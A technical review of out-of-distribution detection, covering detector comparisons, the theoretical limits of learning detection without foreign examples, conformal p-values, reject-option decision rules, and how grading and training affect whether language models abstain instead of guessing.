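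The choice of network matters more than the choice of score. Replacing softmax with Mahalanobis++ lowers the average from 52.7% to 34.9%, but EVA-02 does better even with plain softmax, at 27.0%.

### Why the rankings change

The order of the methods reverses between the two ResNet-50 networks. ASH is the best of the tested scores on the contrastive network and among the worst on the ordinary one. The original Mahalanobis score is the best in the table on the ordinary network but nearly useless on the contrastive one, where it accepts 95.5% of OOD images as in-distribution.

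Krumpl and colleagues studied this effect by fixing the architecture and varying the training. They tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but with different image alterations, schedules and objectives, using eight OOD sets. More accurate networks were better at detecting OOD inputs, as many researchers had assumed, but only up to about 76% accuracy, the level reached by the original 2015 training recipe. Above that, detection became slightly worse as accuracy rose.

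One cause of overlap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images is strong regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. MixUp, for example, trains on blends of two images with blended labels. Such methods increase the overlap by compressing the features and narrowing the range of maximum logits.

The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%. The pairing mattered far more than either the network or the detector alone. ReAct, ASH and SCALE performed at or near their best with the original training recipe, which their inventors had probably used to develop them. SCALE had the best average rank but varied widely. GRAM was steadier, losing an average of only 1.7 percentage points when the recipe changed. For networks with modern training, Krumpl and colleagues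 recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, unless engineers can run their own tests.

The kind of shift also matters. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and similar data. For the three OOD rows in this table, they compared OOD images only with familiar images the network had classified correctly. They tested detecting wrong labels separately.

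| Task | VGG-13 (convolutional network) | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mislabelled familiar images | softmax-based scores | softmax-based scores |
| Near OOD | energy, maximum logit | no single family |
| Middle distance | class averages, decision boundaries, energy | error in reconstructing the features |
| Far OOD | class averages, decision boundaries, nearest neighbours | residual features, including ViM |

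One method chooses a detection score by measuring the network instead of the out-of-distribution data. In a network that has trained for a long time, the features of each class tend to bunch around their mean, and the means line up with the weights of the last layer. The method uses eight measurements of this pattern, called neural collapse, to describe each network. A simple model, trained on VGG-13 networks to match scores to these measurements, then selected about eight of 22 scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best shortlisted score and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice.

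The shortlist does not yet solve the engineer's problem, because the comparison assumes that she will pick the best score on it, which she couldn't identify without OOD examples. The advantage also disappeared for 47 ImageNet networks and for fine-tuned transformers, where a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

### Inputs to language models

Language models also produce logits, one for each token (a word or part of a word) they might write next. These logits are harder to use as a sign of unfamiliarity, because a familiar prompt can have many good continuations. After "My favourite animal is the", no single word is very probable, so the maximum softmax probability is low even though the prompt is familiar.

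In 2023 Jie Ren and colleagues tested detectors on models that summarise or translate text. Perplexity was an unreliable sign that an input came from a different source. Relative Mahalanobis distances, calculated from the model's internal representation of the text, worked better. A newer test by Ni and colleagues also suggests that a model's ordinary output is a weak signal. Mistral-7B with ordinary fine-tuning was little better than guessing at detecting questions from other collections, while the best methods that output a measure of evidence did far better.

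These tests define OOD relative to a small set of fine-tuning texts, so they do not show whether a detector would flag a prompt unlike anything in the model's original training text.

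## Whether detection can work without examples of the unfamiliar

An engineer who adds an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to a trained classifier hopes that inputs from another source will produce unusual logits or features, but she usually has no such inputs to test it on. Li and colleagues argue that this hope is unjustified, and that a better detection score would not justify it. Other researchers reply that the detector only needs to work on the inputs her system will receive, not on every conceivable input.

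### The argument from what a classifier learns

Li and colleagues' argument has three steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart, so it has no reason to learn anything else about its inputs.
2. An input from elsewhere can match a known class on the features that the classifier did learn.
3. Any score computed from the logits or features then treats that input as familiar.

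Suppose a network learns to tell trucks from cars by height. A giraffe is as tall as a truck, so the network labels it "truck" with high softmax probability, and the giraffe's features lie among those of real trucks. The probability shows only how strongly the network favors "truck" over "car", and the short distance in feature space shows only that the giraffe is about as tall as a truck. An engineer can't tell from either measurement whether the input came from the training distribution.

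The first step is the weakest, because networks often learn more than their task requires, as Paplhám and colleagues showed in tests with age-estimation networks. Li and colleagues therefore also claim that even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector without OOD examples can't identify which features matter.

### Missing and irrelevant features

To show that a network can lack the features needed to distinguish unfamiliar inputs, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, since nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart. A Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from the class averages, separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better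 than guessing.

Distinguishing only three classes does not require very varied features, so they also tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each network and each of three OOD collections, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both ImageNet and OOD features, then tested it on new images. An ordinary detector never receives the OOD examples, so the oracle's AUROC approximates the best that any feature-based detector could achieve. The oracle still could not clearly separate ImageNet from the harder collections, such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains related photographs of classes outside the 1,000.

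Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If familiar features formed a ring around a cluster of OOD features, the oracle would fail but a nearest-neighbour detector could succeed.

Irrelevant features cause a different kind of error. Suppose a network has 100 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of familiar images from their class mean averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. OOD images that are typical except for a shift of 4 standard deviations in one feature average 116, which is well within the normal range. If the detector used only that feature, familiar images would average 1 and these OOD images 17. But a different kind of OOD image might differ in another feature.

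To measure this effect, Li and colleagues let the Mahalanobis detector use OOD data. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to ImageNet and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the detector and the oracle.

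The best directions for detecting one OOD collection did not work well for the others. In one transformer, keeping 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that collection but made detection considerably worse on textures and on the plants and animals of iNaturalist.

An engineer can remove some unhelpful directions without out-of-distribution examples. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied PCA to the training features alone and rebuilt each image's features from the main directions before scoring it. This improved scores broadly on convolutional networks. On fine-tuned transformers, using directions specific to the predicted class helped. However, the training data can't show in which direction a particular unfamiliar input will differ.

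### Confident mistakes and ambiguous images

Detectors based on logits can also fail because label uncertainty can be low for an OOD input and high for a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, on cars and trucks. Its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on trucks, so no threshold could separate them. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was similarly confident about many pictures of stripes, which belong to none of its classes.

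To test for the opposite error, the experimenters selected ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. The networks' predictions for these photographs were appropriately uncertain. When the experimenters used logit scores to distinguish the photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to around 0.6.

They also tested 14 networks on three OOD collections. The softmax score had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. On ImageNet-OOD, the figure was 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest version of DINOv2, a model pretrained on a huge number of images.

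Their language example is less convincing. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The OOD inputs included sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, and the detectors accepted at least 95% of them. This counts as a failure of OOD detection, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because SNLI uses the same three labels and a good model should still be able to label the pairs.

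### Common repairs

Ensembles and other Bayesian methods measure disagreement among many models, but only about labels. Li and colleagues point out that this disagreement shrinks as training data accumulate, even though more data from the same source do not make unfamiliar inputs less likely. They fitted a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a network that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the plausible versions of that layer became more alike, and detection worsened until it approached that of a single ordinary network.

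This decline is not inevitable. Enough data can determine all the weights of one linear layer, but more flexible models may still make different predictions. For example, the bird rule and the one-feature rule would still give different answers for penguins that are not birds, however many ordinary animals the surveyor recorded. But this difference can appear only if the designer included both rules.

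Outlier exposure supplies examples directly by training the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of extra images. Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outliers and one without. The outliers improved detection for most collections of new classes but not for handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from the outlier photographs. They also reduced accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the known classes. Training with outliers may therefore make a network worse at classifying the dog in the raincoat, even if it improves detection of the fox.

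Adding an explicit "unseen" class had a similar limitation. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen". It then labelled bottles and cans "unseen", which resemble cups, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Detection improved slowly with model size. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best ordinary detector did much worse than the oracle. Methods that combine logits and features, such as ViM, did better on textures but had no consistent advantage elsewhere.

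Generative models, which model the inputs themselves, can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Li and colleagues found that a similar conflict between fit and detection can arise in feature space. They started with the Gaussian distributions behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats every direction alike. At each step, the distributions fitted familiar images worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved. An engineer who had only training data and chose by fit would therefore have picked the worst detector in the series.

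### When the distributions overlap

These experiments leave open whether some undiscovered method could succeed. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this question with the theory of PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. A detection problem is learnable if some method, trained without any foreign inputs, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that the available rules allow, given enough training inputs. The same method must do this for every pair of training and foreign distributions in a stated range.

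Let α be the share of inputs in use that come from elsewhere. If we ignore confusion between known classes, the error of a rule is

error = (1 − α) × share of familiar inputs rejected + α × share of foreign inputs accepted

In the earlier example, a system trained on the animal survey also receives records from an ostrich farm. Flightless birds other than penguins make up 9% of the survey and all of the farm's records. A rule that accepts everything has an error of α. A rule that rejects only these birds has an error of 0.09 × (1 − α).

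| Share of records from the farm | Error if accepted | Error if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.5% |

Rejecting these birds is better when the farm supplies more than 8.3% of the records. The survey contains no information about that share, so however many animals the surveyor records, no method can choose the right rule both above and below that threshold. Fang and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the distributions overlap, provided the available rules can bring each of the two kinds of error to zero separately.

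Detection is difficult partly because the method must succeed at every value of α. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume instead that the method knows α, and note that detection can then be learnable in some cases with overlap.

AUROC avoids the issue because it does not depend on α. But *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that overlap can prevent learning by this measure too. Suppose dogs make up 20% of the survey, and the extra records could come either from the ostrich farm or from a kennel, where every animal is a dog.

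| Ranking, strangest first | AUROC for the farm | AUROC for the kennel |
|---|---|---|
| flightless birds, dogs, all others | 0.955 | 0.81 |
| dogs, flightless birds, all others | 0.755 | 0.90 |

If the extra records come from the farm, placing flightless birds first gives the best possible result; if they come from the kennel, placing dogs first does. No ranking achieves both, and the survey is the same either way.

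### Restrictions that make detection learnable

Detection can fail even when the distributions of familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap. A finite sample leaves gaps between the training inputs, and a gap may contain either familiar inputs that the sample missed or foreign ones. Fang and colleagues prove that detection in this setting is unlearnable for a wide class of rules of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri extend the result to all possible rules, even for methods that adjust how much data they collect as they go.

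Detection can be learned if the number of possible inputs is finite and the distributions don't overlap. With the eight animal combinations, the system can accept the ones it has observed and reject the rest. It will never accept a foreign animal, and after 100 records it will reject less than 3% of new survey animals on average, whatever their distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that suitable neural networks can also learn in this setting. This helps little with images, because almost every genuine digit would be a new pattern.

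A more useful assumption is that familiar and foreign inputs are always more than τ apart. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example. It never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. Fang and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds under such conditions if the space of inputs is bounded. The detector can still need an enormous amount of data. Wingspans from 0 to 3 metres fill 30 intervals of 10 centimetres, but ten measurements, each divided into 30 intervals, produce about 6 × 10^14 cells.

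Garov and Chaudhuri examined several restrictions and asked whether an engineer could know in advance how much data she would need. In all of these cases, they assumed that the distributions do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable? | Amount of data known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Minimum distance between familiar and foreign inputs | yes | yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
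| Limit on how sharply the density of either distribution can change | yes | yes, under the same condition |
| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region and have a density | yes | no, even if the region's size is limited |

In far-OOD tasks, such as separating photographs from digits, there is plausibly a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In near-OOD tasks the two may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open when such tasks are feasible. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri add that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties and the theorems concern worst cases. An engineer still can't check most of these assumptions from her training data, since they concern inputs she hasn't received.

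### Replies from practice

One reply is that a deployed system only has to work under limited conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how safety engineers specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which they claim a system is safe. The domain of a traffic-sign detector built for European roads excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, even if they hardly appear in the training images. Engineers can collect examples of these rare signs and of foreseeable problems such as fog or a blurred lens.

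This reply is strong for a machine in a controlled factory, but it weakens as a system becomes more autonomous, because the system's surroundings become less predictable. Hodge and colleagues note that for a car that can drive anywhere, the operational design domain covers the whole real world, so restricting the domain no longer excludes anything.

Broad pretraining is another possible solution, since a model that has learned from many kinds of images may have features that its current task does not need. Li and colleagues accept that this usually helps. In their comparison of 54 models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, although their accuracy on the 1,000 familiar classes hardly changed. But ImageNet-21K is a larger collection that includes the classes in ImageNet-OOD, so pretraining can work partly by supplying examples of the supposedly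 unfamiliar classes in advance.

A more fundamental reply is that an input's origin matters less than whether the system makes a harmful mistake. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a benchmark, FD-Shifts, that tests how well scores detect failures of any kind, including wrong labels on familiar images. Simple scores often remain competitive on it, and in a medical-imaging benchmark they also cite, no score beat the maximum softmax probability across all sources of failure. Detecting failures is a better goal for many systems than detecting unfamiliar inputs, and it removes the objection about BART and the image captions. But when an input belongs to a new class, every label the system can give is wrong, so the confident mistake about the giraffe remains a problem under either goal.

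Two papers from 2026 respond to Li and colleagues by testing other data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* found that one near-OOD benchmark had counted a training class as OOD. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so poor results can come from the test instead of the detector. Like Li and colleagues, the paper still found a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle with OOD examples.

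*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared detectors on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Only generative methods protected against model failure by flagging OOD recordings. This supports the criticism of classifier-based methods, but it is more favourable to generative models than the image results are. Combining generative and classifier-based methods protected against more kinds of failure than either did alone. The paper recommends judging detectors by their effect on a practical task, and notes that most existing benchmarks focus on new classes.

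### Conformal p-values

Training data can at least support a guarantee about false alarms. The method comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s. The engineer sets aside n familiar inputs for calibration, without using them to train the classifier or design the score. She computes a strangeness score for each of them and for the new input, then calculates

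p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose she has 99 calibration scores and the new score is higher than all of them. Then p = (1 + 0)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of ranking highest, or less if ties are possible. More generally, flagging every input whose p-value is at most t produces false alarms on at most a share t of familiar inputs, on average. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the classifier.

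The average is over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs, so the false alarm rate with a particular set may be higher. If the engineer flags only inputs that score higher than all 99, there is about a 5% chance that her actual false alarm rate exceeds 3%. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

The guarantee does not cover missed OOD inputs. It would hold even if the score were a random number, and the detector would then catch only 1% of OOD inputs at p = 0.01. It would also hold for the Glow model that assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs it had trained on, even though a detector based on that model would probably flag almost no house numbers.

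The ostrich farm shows the same weakness. Suppose strangeness is 1 minus an animal's frequency in the original survey, and 99 new survey animals include nine flightless birds and one penguin. An ostrich scores the same as the nine flightless birds and lower than the penguin, so its p-value is (1 + 10)/100, or 0.11. With a cut-off of 0.05, the detector accepts every ostrich the farm sends. If none of the 99 has an unseen combination, both a bat and a non-bird penguin get a p-value of 0.01.

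A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the input has a 99% chance of being OOD. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector catches half of them at this cut-off. It will raise about 5 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Stephen Bates and colleagues showed in 2023 that a standard correction for multiple tests can limit the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs. But when OOD inputs are this rare, the correction requires p-values far below 0.01, and 99 calibration scores cannot produce p-values that small.

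## Acting on an unfamiliar input and learning from it

Detecting an unfamiliar input is useful only if the system then responds differently, such as by referring the input to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, divides such a system into a predictor, which assigns a label, and a rejector, which determines whether the system uses it. The rejector has to balance the risk of a mistake against the drawbacks of abstaining, but only some representations of an unseen input provide a number for that comparison.

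### Chow's rule

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the standard rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs c. If the most probable label has probability p, then

expected cost of answering = 1 − p

cost of abstaining = c

The system should answer when its confidence p is at least 1 − c, where c is the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 0.2, it should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.8. With two classes, the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system should never abstain if the penalty is above 0.5.

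When some mistakes are worse than others, the expected loss from giving a label replaces 1 − p. Suppose that calling a cancerous mole harmless has a loss of 50. If a system is 98% sure a mole is harmless, answering "harmless" still has an expected loss of 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the system should refer the patient to a doctor.

### One photograph under four representations

Suppose a wildlife camera photographs its first bat, but its classifier was trained only to label birds and dogs. A wrong label has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of 0.2.

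| Representation | Probability of "bird" | Expected cost of answering "bird" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of one network | 0.99 | 0.01 | answers |
| Average of an ensemble | 0.5 | 0.5 | abstains |
| Credal interval | 0.3 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.7 | depends on the decision rule |
| No ranking | none | unknown | needs a default |

The single network gives a wrong answer. The ensemble avoids it, but only because its members disagree about which wrong label to choose.

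For the credal interval, a worst-case rule compares the highest expected loss of each action. The expected loss from answering can be as high as 0.7, while the loss from abstaining is always 0.2, so the system abstains. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave such rules an axiomatic basis in 1989. Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule in 1974, which allows any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Answering "bird" is best at a probability of 0.99 and abstaining is best at 0.3, so Levi's rule allows both.

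A third rule minimises the greatest possible regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best action. Answering has a maximum regret of 0.5 and abstaining has one of 0.19, so under this rule the system abstains. Manchingal and colleagues also mention reducing the credal set to its centre of mass. Here that gives "bird" a probability of 0.645, and the system abstains again.

The worst-case rule can be too cautious, since it would also abstain on an interval from 0.79 to 0.99. Levi's rule avoids this, but the designer then needs a second rule for choosing among the permitted actions.

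Possibility grades can sometimes determine whether the system should answer. If they are upper bounds on probability, and "dog" has a possibility of 0.15, then "bird" has a probability of at least 0.85 and the system can answer. With a ranking function, the system must also assume a value for ε. If "dog" has rank 1, its probability is about ε, so the system answers if ε is 0.1 and abstains if ε is 0.3. An ordering alone can show that "bird" is more plausible than "dog", but not whether the difference is large enough to justify answering.

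If the input is unranked, Chow's rule has nothing to compare with 0.2, so the designer has to supply a default. Abstaining is a sensible default when a person is available and unranked inputs are rare. They would not be rare if the system left every unseen photograph unranked.

### Including the chance that an input is foreign

These calculations all assumed that the photograph showed a bird or a dog. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) extends Chow's rule to cases where it shows neither. Let π be the share of inputs that are foreign, meaning from outside the training distribution, and let g(x) be the density of x among foreign inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is foreign are g(x) × π/(1 − π).

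Let r(x) be the expected cost of the label if x is familiar. Suppose rejecting a familiar input costs c, answering a foreign one costs a, and rejecting a foreign one costs b. Then

average cost of answering = P(familiar | x) × r(x) + P(foreign | x) × a

average cost of rejecting = P(familiar | x) × c + P(foreign | x) × b

Dividing both by P(familiar | x) and rearranging shows that the system should reject x when

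r(x) + (a − b) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) > c

With no foreign inputs, π is 0 and this becomes Chow's rule. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every rejection has a loss of 0.2, the system should answer only when the chance that its label is right, after accounting for the chance that no label is right, is at least 0.8. The table shows how large g(x) must be before the system rejects an input.

| Confidence in the label if x is familiar | 1% of inputs foreign | 10% of inputs foreign |
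|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 23.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.90 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

A confident label can therefore outweigh evidence that an input is foreign, but only up to a limit. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form for a system that may reject only a fixed share of its inputs. They also prove that thresholding softmax alone can give arbitrarily bad decisions when a new class appears. Suppose one photograph has a 90% chance of being a bat, 9% of being a bird and 1% of being a dog. A perfect classifier of birds and dogs compares only those two classes, so it reports "bird" with 90% confidence. For a second photograph, with a 70% chance of being a bird and 30% of being a dog, it reports "bird" with only 70% confidence. A softmax threshold of 0.8 would accept the first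 photograph as a bird, although it is probably a bat, and reject the second, which probably is a bird.

The harms of different errors are often hard to measure in the same units, so Franc and colleagues also consider setting limits on the share of familiar inputs a system rejects and the share of foreign inputs it accepts. The best rule still adds label risk to a multiple of g(x). In an artificial example with known distributions, the system had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of foreign ones. A rule using label risk alone could not meet these limits. A rule using g(x) alone mislabelled 15.7% of the familiar inputs it accepted, and a rule using both quantities mislabelled 13.3%, although these two rules had the same AUROC of 0.88.

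The gain was smaller with real detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, the error rate on accepted familiar images was 0.676% for softmax, 0.665% for nearest neighbours and 0.652% for the two combined. The method also used examples of both familiar and foreign images to set the weight between the two scores.

Those examples are hard to do without. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) extend Fang and colleagues' impossibility result, showing that no method can learn this combined rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the distributions. They propose recording unlabelled inputs while the system is in use, then training a second classifier to distinguish them from the training data. If 10% of the recorded inputs are foreign and some kind of image is twice as common among the recorded inputs as in training, g(x) for that kind is (2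 − 0.9)/0.1, or 11. The system can then learn about foreign inputs without labels, but only after it has started receiving them.

### Grading that rewards guessing

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

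Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the remaining 40, one model abstains and the other guesses, getting 10 right. The model that guesses scores 70 and the model that abstains scores 60, so a developer who selects models by score will choose the one that guesses.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

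p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2, which contradicts its own formula.) The guesser now scores 70 − 90, or −20, and the honest model still scores 60. This is Chow's rule on a different scale. An abstention cost of 0.2 corresponds to a target of 0.8 and a penalty of 4 points.

Kalai and colleagues also connect these errors to the Good-Turing estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model trained only to predict text to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts such one-off facts with recurring patterns such as grammar, which models can learn without these errors. OpenAI's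 *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that false answers are still avoidable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. But that requires the model's uncertainty to reliably predict its mistakes.

### Tests of the remedy

Many models rarely abstain even when told the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties from 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

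Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the same pattern in ten models from 2025. They also asked each model for its confidence and applied the threshold rule to that figure themselves, instead of leaving the decision to the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved every model's score when penalties were 10 or more. The average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004 for GPT-5-nano and from −0.517 to −0.169 for Gemini 3 Flash.

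Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. However, all ten average scores remained below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, which differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. A correct decision rule could not make up for such inaccurate probabilities.

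The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. Of 20 paraphrases of one prompt, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%. The models didn't have to work out a threshold from a penalty, which may partly explain why this instruction worked better. *I-CALM* (2026) treats prompts that state payoffs as a practical measure for models that users can't retrain.

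Training has a larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The table shows the model's results on difficult mathematics problems, including its average score per 100 problems under two grading penalties.

| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
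| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors but also lost one correct answer in a hundred. A penalty of 10 lost about three correct answers for each error it prevented, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on everything.

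Each of these models suits one level of risk. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, but it adjusted only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that in an earlier method of this kind, the size of the reward gave the model little information about the confidence target. The paper introduces a schedule for varying the target during training and claims to be the first to make one model follow different targets.

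*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains a model to state a confidence that works for any target. Averaging the reward over all targets from 0 to 1 gives

reward = v − (p − v)²

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 loses 0.24 on average and stating 1 loses 0.4, so accuracy about one's own confidence pays. In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison, though, a similar method scored lower than their separately trained models whenever errors carried a penalty.

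Most of these experiments test whether models abstain on difficult questions, which may not be unfamiliar. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained on one set of medical questions also answered fewer questions and made fewer errors on a second set. Both sets contain medical exam questions, so the second differs only modestly from the first.

### The cost of abstaining too often

A system that always abstains never gives a wrong answer, but it does no useful work. In a 50-question test reported in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated unsupported answers from two models, but the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Since their overall accuracy was at least 96%, that 10% was at most two questions.

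Suppose a detector rejects 5% of 10,000 familiar inputs, and the classifier would have labelled all 500 correctly. At a penalty of 0.2 each, these rejections add up to 100. Catching a foreign input reduces its penalty from 1 to 0.2, so the detector must catch 125 of them to offset the false rejections. If it catches 80% of foreign inputs, it lowers the total penalty only when they make up more than about 1.5% of all inputs. If the penalty for answering a foreign input is 1,000 instead of 1, catching a single one is enough.

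In safety engineering, abstention is acceptable only if the fallback is safe. Hodge and colleagues describe the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended surroundings. Engineers have to plan what the system does immediately after an alarm, how they will assess the effect, and how they will correct the cause. For a driverless car, the immediate response might be to slow down, which is itself risky on a motorway. If the car stopped at every rare road sign, it would fail at part of the job its safety case covers.

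The burden of an abstention also depends on how many other inputs the system rejects. A reviewer who can check 100 photographs a day may handle the first 100 referrals easily, but the next 100 will wait until the following day. A fixed limit on the share of rejected inputs, as in Narasimhan and colleagues' version of the problem, fits this situation better than a constant penalty of 0.2 per abstention.

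### When a bat finally appears

Suppose the surveyor's 101st animal is a bat, and a biologist confirms the identification. How easily a system can use this record depends on how it represented bats before then.

| Earlier treatment of the bat | Effect of the confirmed record |
|---|---|
| Probability 0, possibility 0 or infinite rank | none under the usual conditioning rules |
| Add-one estimate | rises from 1/108 to 2/109 |
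| Interval of probabilities | moves from 0–2.0% to 1.0–2.9% |
| Finite rank | the bat can become the most plausible world |
| Unranked | somebody must first give it a place |

The first row applies to a system that updates its old beliefs. A system that instead recalculates relative frequencies from all 101 records can raise its estimate for the bat from 0 to 1/101, but only if it kept the earlier records and did not discard the new one as an error.

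The interval in the third row comes from Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996), which uses many priors at once. After n bats in N records, the probability that the next animal is a bat lies between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s). The designer chooses s, which is 2 here. Unlike the add-one estimate, these limits don't depend on how many combinations the table lists. The first record already narrows the interval, whereas with a credal set containing every distribution it would stay at 0 to 1.

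When an input has a finite rank, the amount of evidence needed depends on its starting rank. In Komo and Beierle's ranking, the bat starts at 0, so an improvement operator that adds 1 to every world the report excludes puts the bat ahead of all the others after one report. A flying penguin starts at 2 and would need three reports.

If the bat was unranked, its record alone does not determine its rank. The surveyor could rank it by frequency, which would tie it with the ordinary penguin at one record each. A biologist might rank it higher because bats are common elsewhere. If the bat was missing from the domain, the surveyor must add it and recheck every general statement that held without it, such as "everything that flies is a bird".

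If an image classifier has no output for "bat", engineers have to add one and retrain the network on labelled examples. They are more likely to have those examples if the classifier abstains on photographs of bats, because a reviewer can then label them "bat" and save them for training. If it instead answers "bird" with 99% confidence, the photograph may enter the records as a bird and train the next classifier to make the same mistake.

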